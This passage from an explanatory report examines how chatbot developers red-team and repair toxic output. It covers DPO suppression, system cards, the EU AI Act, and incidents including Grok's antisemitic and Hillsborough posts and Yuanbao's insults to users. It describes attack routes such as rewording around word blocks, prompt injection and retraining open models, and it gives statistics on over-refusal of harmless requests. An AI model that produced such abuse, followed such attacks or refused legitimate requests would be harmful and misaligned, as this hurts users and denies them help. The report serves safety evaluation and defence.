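The repairs in MART carried over better. Human judges found that violations on Anthropic's prompts, which were not used in training, fell from 12.1 to 4.9 per cent, a relative improvement at least as large as on the researchers' own prompts. But both sets consist of attacks in normal language. Ge and colleagues also tried training the target against a very different kind of attack, in which a program adds strange, ungrammatical text to a harmful request. These attacks drew the most harmful replies in the first round, but one round of repair was enough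 to weaken them. The repaired target improved only modestly on attacks in normal language, perhaps because it had mainly learned to spot the strange text.

More recent results are promising, though less directly about toxic text. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems devise training methods and data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. The best repairs also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop them, in conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is evidence that a repair for deception reduces deception elsewhere, but a developer can't infer from it whether training against racist jokes will also prevent encouragement of self-harm.

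Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, come closer to answering that question with a different method. They identified the parameters that contribute most to harmful replies and set them to zero, except for those that matter for ordinary tasks. They did this separately for several kinds of harm, excluding requests that belonged to two kinds at once. When they removed the parameters found using requests for malicious software, the model also produced much less hate speech and sexual content. Most other combinations gave similar results.

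Different harms therefore seem to share some of the model's internal machinery, which gives some hope that fixing one will reduce others. But removing parameters is different from safety training, and a chatbot trained to avoid one kind of abuse might learn something much narrower than avoiding harm in general. Damage can also spread. Orgad and colleagues also studied previously harmless models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after researchers trained them on bad medical advice.

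### Does training remove the toxic behaviour or suppress it?

Lee and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 to see what DPO had changed. Before applying DPO, they had found components whose activity made insults, obscenities or sexual words more likely. Subtracting one of these from the model's internal calculations reduced toxicity, which suggests the components contributed to it.

DPO left the toxic components almost unchanged. It made tiny changes to parameters throughout the model, which together moved the model's calculations away from the conditions that activated those components. The researchers call this a bypass. To test the explanation, they made seven of the components easier to activate. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

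They suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model is partly responsible. It preserves the model's other abilities by discouraging large changes, so it may also preserve the toxic behaviour. They did not train a model without the penalty to test this.

Orgad and colleagues removed only five to ten of every million parameters from newer models, yet harmful replies fell sharply even under strong attacks. This worked much better on models with safety training than on the raw models they came from. Across saved versions of OLMo 3 7B, the harmful parameters became easier to separate from the useful ones as training went on, especially once preference training began. Besides teaching a model to refuse, training evidently changes how the ability to produce harmful text is organised inside it.

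The ability to produce harmful replies survives, however. Further training on harmful examples largely restored it even after the researchers had removed the parameters, though some of the restored replies resembled harmful advice without containing any. Llama 3 8B also rewrote its own replies to be toxic, which suggests the same thing.

It is safer for a developer to assume that the training only suppressed the toxic behaviour. If the developer releases the model's parameters, other people can undo the training. If it runs the chatbot on its own computers, users can't change the parameters, but an unusual message may still activate what the training bypassed.

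Removing the parameters outright is not yet a practical alternative. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, which would be useful in a chatbot that helps moderators. But they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about money. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as insight rather than a deployable defence.

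### When the repaired chatbot refuses too much

Over-refusal often begins with one-sided training data. Suppose the developers collect 1,000 messages about islanders, all requests for cruel jokes, and train the chatbot to decline every one. The chatbot can get every example right by declining whenever it sees the word "islanders", and will then refuse to help an islander write a wedding speech. If the developers add 1,000 harmless messages about islanders, each paired with a helpful answer, the word predicts a refusal only half the time, so the chatbot has to use the rest of the message.

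In an early experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small chatbot with safe replies from the start, and it changed the subject so often that its conversation suffered. Its replies to polite conversation scored 0.072 for word overlap with real human replies, against 0.153 for an ordinary chatbot. The researchers then trained it further on ordinary conversations, which raised the score to 0.187 but undid most of the safety gain. A classifier had flagged 0.05 per cent of its replies to Reddit before this further training and flagged 13.2 per cent afterwards, not far below the 15.9 per cent for a chatbot with no safety training.

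Mixing enough safe replies into the ordinary conversations gave a conversation score of 0.186, with only 0.2 per cent of replies flagged. The balance between the two kinds of example mattered a great deal, so a developer who retrains a chatbot for an unrelated purpose has reason to keep the safety examples in the training data.

Ge and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal by selecting which answers to train on. When asked for a tweet accusing somebody of taking hard drugs because of where they lived, the chatbot called the idea a harmful stereotype and declined. The researchers left this answer out because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness, despite scoring 0.91 for safety. They kept an answer to a question about dodging tax, which said that this was illegal and then suggested what to ask an accountant about legal savings. Over the four rounds, helpfulness fell by 3 to 4 per cent on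 their own test and hardly at all on a public one. But their own test used everyday questions about subjects such as education and relationships, which even an over-cautious chatbot is unlikely to refuse.

A better test uses harmless requests that look like harmful ones. For toxic text, a woman might quote an abusive message and ask how to report it, or a teacher might ask how to explain the history of a slur. The over-refusal rate is the share of such requests that the chatbot declines.

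*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a well-known older test set, and between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. A low refusal rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot no longer over-refuses, especially since developers have had years to tune their models on such questions.

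Some refusals come from a filter rather than from the chatbot itself. On a set of requests called OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4 per cent of those sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model declined another 6.2 per cent. Retraining the model could remove at most about a quarter of these refusals. Anthropic would have to adjust the filter to remove the rest.

*RefusalBench* (2026) put identical biology questions to models from different developers and found refusal rates from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent. Three models refused more than half of the questions written as legitimate research requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of these but only 51.9 per cent of the borderline questions, so caution about risk does not fully explain its refusals. Because developers are unusually cautious about biology, these rates are weak evidence of how the same models handle a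 question about insults.

Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data is the obvious remedy, and the islander example supports it. Xu's experiment supports only the weaker claim that harmless data helps, because it used ordinary conversation, which restored the chatbot's normal conversational behaviour but contains few requests that resemble abuse. According to Ge and colleagues, Meta used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data for Llama 2-Chat. Even a large amount of helpfulness data may not be enough if none of it mentions the subjects that the chatbot has learned to avoid. Developers who write look-alikes for training also need to keep some back for testing, since a chatbot can memorise the ones it was trained on.

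## What do developers test and publish before a release today?

When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what it found. Both companies released a leading model in September 2026, and the cards for these models cover harmful text, hacking, biological weapons and the behaviour of AI agents.

The practice is only a few years old. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum published short accounts of how its members tested their systems. Microsoft described its weekly rounds of testing on Bing Chat, and OpenAI described its work with outside experts. OpenAI began recruiting these experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released GPT-4, and eventually had 41 people from 13 fields, including law, healthcare and nuclear risk. If it spread them evenly, about six worked in the two fields closest to toxic text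 (fairness, and trust and safety). The experts tested early versions of the model, then versions with protections that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI summarised the results in GPT-4's system card and acknowledged that some of the risks remained.

### Tests built from the hardest conversations

By 2026 OpenAI's models scored so high on its older safety tests that there was little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore relies on Production Benchmarks, which are conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The score is the share of replies that don't break OpenAI's policies. The company tests the model without the filters and other safeguards used in the finished product.

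OpenAI warns that the failure rates on these tests greatly overstate how often its models fail in ordinary conversations. The choice of cases can also distort the comparison between an old model and a new one. Suppose an old and a new chatbot each fail on 5 per cent of requests, but on different ones. If the developer builds a test from the old chatbot's failures, the new one will pass about 95 per cent of it and the old one almost none, although they are equally safe. OpenAI says it expected earlier versions of GPT to score badly on a separate set of prompts for a similar reason, because attacker models had written those prompts to beat those versions.

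OpenAI reports that Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety evaluation. Some of that lead may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. But half of the attack prompts came from an attacker model whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

For self-harm and violence, OpenAI also tested longer conversations in which no single message reveals what the user intends. In an invented example, a user mentions giving away a pet and later asks about a medicine, and the model has to connect the two. OpenAI ran these tests on the model both alone and with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reports significant gains on all of these tests.

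A separate set of tests covers users under 18, in six categories:

- sexual content
- self-harm
- eating disorders
- emotional reliance on the chatbot
- gore
- age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges

OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on. It had also included teenage safety in the later stages of Astra's training. For example, Astra is supposed to refuse romantic roleplay with teenagers and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

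OpenAI mentions only one decline in its account of these tests. Astra scored lower than Sol on hateful requests that combine text with an image, but the difference was not statistically significant. It may well be due to chance, or it could be a real decline that the test was too small to detect. With 200 requests, for example, a rise from 10 failures to 16 would usually not count as significant, although it would mean 60 per cent more hateful replies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests in its description of the test, so readers can't tell how large a decline it could have missed.

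### A published worst-case score

One of OpenAI's tests measures something close to the worst case. Automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. Each attacker has a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI plots the pass rate for different numbers of attempts, which shows how quickly the model fails against a persistent user. This is much more informative than an average, because even a small chance of failure adds up over many tries. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

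However, this test has little to do with abuse. OpenAI scores each reply by whether it could meaningfully help with a harmful request, so an abusive refusal would presumably pass. The fixed attack prompts cover biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, so they wouldn't show how easily someone could provoke Astra into racist or sexual abuse.

### How Anthropic's results moved between releases

Anthropic updated its tests several times in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, introduced harder tests of the model's safeguards. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three more changes: a new category for illegal drugs, separate tests for self-harm and disordered eating, and a merged category for the sexual exploitation of children.

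According to the same summary, Mythos Preview gave a harmless reply to 97.84 per cent of harmful single-message requests, 1.4 percentage points less than Opus 4.6. Harmful replies were therefore nearly three times as common, at about 2.2 per cent compared with 0.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. The new drugs category may explain some of the increase, if the two rates cover different requests.

In June, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chatbot, and said it was working on the training of future models. It was sensible to make a quick repair rather than wait for a better one. But other companies also build chatbots on Anthropic's models and write their own system prompts,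 so their users would not automatically benefit from the change.

Anthropic has described testing how its models handle self-harm with three kinds of artificial messages: clearly worrying requests, harmless questions about subjects such as suicide prevention, and ambiguous cases such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. It runs these tests without the system prompt, so they should still reveal a weakness in the model that a new prompt hides.

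Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, opens with a summary that describes the safety results in words. The table lists them beside OpenAI's. Each result compares a model with its predecessor on its developer's own tests, so the table doesn't show which developer's model is safer.

| | GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | Claude Opus 5.5, from the summary by Anthropic |
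|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests overall | As good as GPT-5.6 Sol or better | Broadly comparable to Opus 5, but slightly worse on single messages, mainly about illegal drugs |
| Hate | Lower than Sol on requests with images, not statistically significant | No separate result |
| Self-harm | Better than Sol, including in long conversations | Mental health results comparable to Opus 5 |
| Sexual content and children | Better than Sol on sexual content for users under 18 | Child safety results comparable to Opus 5 |
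| Several turns | Better than earlier models against persistent attackers | Better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations |
| Harmless requests | Fewer refusals than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 | Rarely refused |
| Number of test cases | Not stated in the description | Not stated |
| Evaluator | "Graders", not described | Not stated |

Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual decline. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8, and in September it called Opus 5.5 broadly comparable to Opus 5. If each release produced a fifth more harmful replies than the last, the company might still call each pair comparable, but the number would have roughly doubled after four releases. These results don't establish that this has happened, but a developer could rule it out by running the same test on every release and publishing the scores.

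Developers have good reason to change their tests, because old tests eventually become too easy and attackers find new methods. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its test conversations about tracking and surveillance to match newer kinds of misuse. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores in its latest card with those in earlier ones, since its policies, graders and test cases have changed. OpenAI partly solves this by rerunning some older models on the new tests. A small fixed set of tests that the company never used for training would still help show the long-term trend, even if most scores were high.

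### What outside testers looked at

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) tells customers that external evaluators tested the model before release, including Frontier Design and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, rather than whether it gives harmful replies. It had 10 business days of access for its capability tests and did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning roughly whether it behaves as intended.

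METR also explains the terms of its work with Anthropic. It worked without pay and drafted the summary itself. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. This explanation is unusually clear, and other outside testers could usefully copy it, but the summary does not cover hate or self-harm.

OpenAI had internal and external testers look for ways past Astra's safety training. It also worked with Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent. To learn whether outsiders tested a chatbot for toxic text, a reader therefore has to check what each of them did rather than rely on a list of names.

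Competitors do some of the outside testing. Ticong (June 2026) reported in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that contractors for Meta had used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. The prompts concerned risks to young people.

Unlike most of the tests in a system card, testing through an ordinary account covers the complete product, including the filters and whatever the company does differently for teenagers. A team can also compare several chatbots directly by giving them the same prompts and judging the replies by the same standard. Meta competes with all three companies, though, so outsiders would need to see the prompts and replies before trusting any ranking it produced.

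### What the law requires

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and the European Commission can add other models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers who breach it.

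Article 55 requires testing for systemic risks but does not mention toxic text. The Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach, or from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A popular chatbot that regularly encouraged self-harm might qualify as a threat to public health, though an insult to one user clearly would not. The Act's introductory text also mentions the spread of discriminatory content.

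In practice, developers have more reason to focus on dangers other than toxic text. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, lists four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Toxic text isn't on the list, so a developer would have to test for it under Article 55 only if it concluded that such text was a systemic risk in its own right.

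The Act requires developers to describe their adversarial testing in technical documentation, which they give to the EU's AI Office when it asks. They don't have to publish the test cases or the results.

### Does red-teaming reassure people more than it should?

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told federal agencies to develop guidelines for red-teaming, which it defined to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that red-teaming was too vague to be relied on so heavily. Feffer later led the simulation that compared testers' instructions.

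The researchers examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises. The exercises were those on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two by Anthropic, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The researchers found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, who should do it or what to publish afterwards. They wrote that using it to answer every concern about safety "verges on security theater", meaning a display of security that does little to make anyone safer.

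The organisations published examples of harmful behaviour from three of the six exercises, and a complete set of attacks from only one, Anthropic's set of 38,961. None of them reported the full cost. All six exercises found problems, but no developer decided against releasing its model. It was often difficult to tell whether the fixes had worked. Feffer and colleagues point to a conflict of interest, because a company's own testers may be unwilling to recommend stopping a release, and they add that outsiders usually don't have the power to stop one.

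Published accounts of red-teaming can be misleading. The Frontier Model Forum credits DeepMind's project with about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses". That figure appears to be the total number of questions that Perez and colleagues generated by plain sampling, of which 18,444 drew an offensive reply.

Feffer and colleagues want developers to keep red-teaming. In every case they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They wrote a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The 2026 documents cover some of these questions better than others.

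OpenAI makes clear which version its testers examined and with what protections by separating tests of the model alone from tests with safeguards. Anthropic describes Fable 5's weak areas and how it repaired them, but the phrase "largely dealt with" doesn't show how much of the problem remained.

The developers do worse at stating how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI writes that its tests check whether the model meets "our safety bar", but its description of the tests doesn't give the score required. Readers can therefore learn that Astra is better than Sol without knowing whether either is good enough.

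Outsiders also could not repeat tests built from private material. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the test wrongly. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing if OpenAI made the same kind of mistake in a private test for hate or self-harm.

Developers also still lack a common method, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI draws many of its test cases from real use, while Anthropic has written artificial ones for self-harm, and the two companies divide harmful text into different categories. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of an earlier OpenAI system card, the blogger thezvi called that card "stingy" beside Anthropic's and proposed that every lab run every other lab's tests. The labs could then compare results without agreeing on a single best test, but this would be expensive,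 and they would have to share test cases they now keep private.

One part of the criticism is less convincing for toxic text. Feffer and colleagues distinguish risks whose definition people agree on, such as leaking private information, from risks whose definition is disputed, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with disputed risks. The researchers think this is too many, partly because efforts to reduce these risks have led chatbots to refuse harmless requests. Disagreement is a good reason for testers to state their criterion and check for over-refusal. But people who disagree about exactly what counts as hate speech can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell a distressed user to starve herself.

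Developers have reasons to withhold some of what they find. Detailed examples could help attackers, particularly when the model is already public. Anthropic has treated findings about national security as too sensitive to publish without a careful disclosure process. Feffer and colleagues add that a complete record could overwhelm its intended readers. A published test can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well on it without being safer.

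These are good reasons to keep attack prompts private, but they don't apply to the number of test cases, the evaluator's error rate, the cost, or a list of harms that nobody tested for. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the cost and the list of untested harms. An attacker would gain little from learning that a developer had used 400 requests to test for hate, but a reader could use that number to judge how much to trust a good result.

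## Why do toxic replies still reach users?

A chatbot can do well in every test before release and still send users abusive replies afterwards. Some failures are too rare for the tests to catch. Others appear because the developer changes the product, users talk to it in ways the testers didn't, or somebody else modifies the model.

### When the developer changes the product

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames. It also wrote a poem in Turkish threatening Turkey's president, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025). Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into some of this, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some of the Nazi references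 came without such prompting.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the days before. Over the weekend of 4 July, it added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Two news reports linked the posts to this line: Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed it on the Tuesday.

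xAI itself blamed the other change. By its account, which Engadget quotes at length, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back some old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human. xAI found that these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. This is much like the yea-sayer effect that Dinan and colleagues had described four years earlier, on a network where anyone could start the thread and everyone could read the reply.

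xAI says it identified the lines by experimenting with the instructions. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments without the old code, so they can't tell how much the weekend's addition contributed.

On either explanation, testing the model alone would have missed the fault, because it came from text that xAI's software gave the model. A fairly simple test could have caught it. Before an update goes live, the developer gives the chatbot the complete instructions it will receive in use, has it answer a few hundred threads that already contain hateful posts, and runs a classifier over the replies. If the updated Grok responded hatefully to 1 per cent of such threads, a test of 300 independent threads would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault ($1-0.99^{300}$).

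xAI also had a warning in May 2025, when Grok engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then made the prompt public. Outsiders could therefore read the new instruction in July, but reading an instruction is a poor way to predict how a model will respond to it.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that system prompts affect how readily a model refuses (response bias) more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). If a new prompt mostly makes a chatbot bolder or more cautious without improving its judgement, the developer needs to rerun the tests for over-refusal as well as those for toxic replies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) divides the life of an AI system into seven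 stages, from inception to retirement, and calls for red-teaming at every stage. Two of these stages are deployment and maintenance, and most of what a system card reports happens before either.

Toxic replies also reach more users when a faulty update is withdrawn slowly. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but the update stayed live until about three in the afternoon, 16 hours in all. Restoring the previous version before looking for the cause would probably have spared users several hours of these replies.

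### Languages the tests neglect

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built an early large test of toxicity outside English, *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. They took the openings of web documents in 17 languages, had models continue each one ten times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API. They then grouped the languages by how much training material exists for each. The table gives the average toxicity scores of three multilingual models.

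| Model | Most material | Medium | Least material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

All three did worst in the languages with the least text, but the differences are modest. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share of openings that drew at least one toxic continuation rose only from 26.4 to 27.1 per cent. The gap might be wider in languages the test leaves out, since all 17 it covers are fairly well supplied with text. Hindi and Czech were the two languages in which every model scored high, and the true Hindi figures may be worse because Perspective API misses some abuse in Hindi. Jain and colleagues tested the models without the filters that surround a finished chatbot, though filters can have the same weakness.

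The models in the 2024 test are now old, but newer chatbots still perform worse in some languages than in others. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested the most widely used chatbots in Persian and English. The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reports that all of them were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian. Failing to reject a hateful claim is less serious than volunteering one, but it gives the user the impression that the chatbot agrees.

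### Long conversations, companions and children

In January 2026 Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent, told a user asking for help with code to "get lost" and called one request "dumb". The user had written nothing offensive, according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). Tencent checked its logs, found no sign that a person had typed the insults, and apologised for "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". Six weeks later a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year picture and kept requesting changes. Yuanbao eventually produced a picture with an obscenity about his mother in place of the greeting. This time Tencent blamed abnormal output in multi-turn conversations, as TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026) reports.

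Tens of millions of people use Yuanbao every day, so "low-probability" may well be accurate as an average. But the average is misleading if the risk is concentrated in certain conversations, as the January case suggests. That user received insults twice within two hours. If every reply carried the same tiny, independent risk, many people would have received one insult before anyone received two in such a short time, yet The Star knew of no earlier complaints. In both cases the user was asking for repeated changes to the same piece of work. A tester could imitate this by playing a fussy customer for 30 turns, but most of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single messages.

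Single-message tests are also a poor guide to how well a chatbot resists deliberate attacks. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models trained to resist single-message attacks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation.

Companion chatbots play a character and encourage long, intimate conversations. They may be meant to provide sexual talk to adults who ask for it, but sending the same text to a child is a serious failure. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, said in October 2026 that SpaceXAI (xAI's new name) had stopped its companions, including one called Ani, from holding sexually explicit conversations with UK users. The change followed discussions with Ofcom and came well after the product's release. Because it applies to the UK, a tester in London may now get different replies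 from Ani than a teenager in another country would.

Ofcom gave no figures for how often children received such replies. It also said that the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, has gaps that prevent it from investigating illegal images that people make with Grok's separate, standalone service. Developers can be slow to look for this kind of failure themselves because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company may profit from a fun, addictive chatbot even if some vulnerable users suffer.

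### Users learn from one another

In March 2026, many X users began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it produced them. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism and a post falsely blaming Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died. X began an urgent investigation (OECD, *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts*, 2026), and British MPs questioned one of its executives (Carroll, *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*, 2026).

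Because Grok answers in public, every successful request showed other users what to ask for. X deleted the posts that Sky News flagged but announced no change to Grok's protections. Harris noticed that Grok was not answering some requests for vulgar comments, which may mean that somebody had blocked particular words. If so, users could get around the block by rewording their requests. The chatbot that Ge and colleagues repaired had the same weakness, failing far more often on new attacks than on old ones.

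A developer therefore has to fix the chatbot's tendency to write abuse on request, then test the fix with new wordings. The developer also has to define abuse broadly enough. Grok told one critic that its Hillsborough post was not hate speech under UK law because football fans are not a protected group. A tester who used that definition and looked only for hate speech would have passed the post.

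### Copies that the developer no longer controls

If a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further. Wang and colleagues write that a little further training is generally enough to break the safeguards. People also share versions they advertise as "uncensored".

*RAS* (2026) studies how refusals change in altered models of this kind. It recommends screening a model before use, and also testing its behaviour, checking that it is still useful, having people review the results, and assessing the risks of the particular deployment. A company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded copy has good reason to do all this, because the original developer's test results may no longer apply to that copy. For toxic text, testing refusals alone would not be enough, because a refusal can itself be abusive.

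The developer of an open model can't ban people who use a downloaded copy or make them install a fix, so the best time to act is before release. Wang and colleagues think that realistic tests of an open model should assume that attackers will retrain it. The developer could therefore retrain a copy itself and check its replies. If they are unacceptable, it can still keep the parameters private.

### What reported incidents can show

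Several organisations keep public records of AI failures. The entry on Yuanbao in AI Incident Database's *Report 6883* (2026) rests on a press article, and OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) offers a short machine-written summary. A toxic reply usually gets into such a database only if the user saves it, posts it and attracts a journalist's attention. The number of public reports is roughly

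$$n \times p \times v$$

where $n$ is the number of replies that the chatbot gives, $p$ is the share that are toxic, and $v$ is the chance that a toxic reply becomes public.

A private chatbot can be ten times as likely as a public one to give a toxic reply, yet have only a fifth as many reports on record. Suppose a chatbot on a public network gives 10 million replies and one in 100,000 is toxic. If half of those 100 toxic replies attract attention, there are 50 reports. Suppose another chatbot answers in private, gives 100 million replies, and one in 10,000 is toxic. If only one in 1,000 of those 10,000 toxic replies becomes public, there are ten reports.

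Grok's prominence in these records, and in this section, is therefore weak evidence that it is worse than chatbots that talk to people in private. Incident reports can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes what led up to it, but not how common it is. A yearly rise in reports may only mean that more people are using chatbots.

Conversations that users choose to share, like those Yan and colleagues collected, have a similar bias, because people tend to share what is funny, useful or shocking. Developers have much better evidence in their own logs. They could label a random sample, report the number of toxic replies and describe how they chose the sample, without publishing any conversations.

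Official reports don't necessarily show how often a chatbot fails. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual reports X had produced assessed Grok, although the chatbot is built into X.

### What developers do after release

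Developers rely partly on users to tell them about failures. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly, Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*. Users did help, but this also meant that the public was testing Grok.

Reviewing user reports takes time, too. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected illegal hate and terror content reported through its UK tool within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of it within 48 hours. X met these targets in its first quarterly figures, though Ofcom is still concerned about how effectively it removes the illegal content. Even a company that met the 24-hour average could review reports of something like the 2025 Grok episode, which lasted 16 hours, only after it had ended.

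Automatic monitoring can react sooner. Wang and colleagues recommend classifying whole conversations, because harm can build up over many replies that each look acceptable. They also recommend having a red team try to get harmful replies without setting off the monitor. For toxic text, even a crude alarm might help. If a classifier normally flags one public reply in 1,000 and suddenly flags one in 50, something has probably changed, although most of the flags may be wrong.

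When a few people make most of the harmful requests, the developer can close their accounts. If 1 per cent of users send 60 per cent of such requests, banning them could remove up to 60 per cent, until they open new accounts. Wang and colleagues therefore want more research on detecting multiple accounts and confirming identity. Masnick and Bode, in *grok*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, also mention people arrested for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X had reported them. Bans and arrests don't protect people who get toxic replies to harmless requests, like the Yuanbao user who was debugging his code.

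A patch, such as a restored prompt or a new filter, can stop a failure within hours if the developer hosts the model. To keep the failure from coming back, the developer can turn it into a test that runs before every update. The exact conversation from the incident is a weak test on its own, because a patch may fix only that wording. The table lists ways to build broader tests.

| Incident | Conversation to keep | What to vary |
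|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | A reply to a thread that already contains hateful posts | The group under attack, the language, the user's question |
| Yuanbao, early 2026 | A long series of harmless changes to one piece of work | The task, the number of changes, the user's patience |
| Grok, March 2026 | A request for abuse of a named group | The wording, and groups that the law doesn't protect, such as football fans |

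### Should testers put the product before social bias?

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, argue that much red-teaming research addresses the wrong problems. They distinguish the model, the product built on it, and the system, which includes the product's monitoring, staff and users. They want testers to attack the whole product, behave as its real users and attackers would, and judge replies against a written specification of what the product must not do.

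Their reason is that the harm in a text depends on where it appears. A tool for novelists might need to write hateful dialogue, while a maths tutor for children should not. A tester who has only the model can't tell which rule applies. They also cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models and ignored how people would use them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a related warning that systems with several AI agents can behave safely in simple, controlled settings and then fail in more complex ones.

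Wang and colleagues would also test each safeguard separately. Suppose the model and its filter each miss 10 per cent of hateful requests. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the requests get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10 per cent do and the filter adds nothing. The cases above support testing the whole product. xAI's instructions caused Grok's failure in July 2025, and the trouble in March 2026 spread because Grok answered in public.

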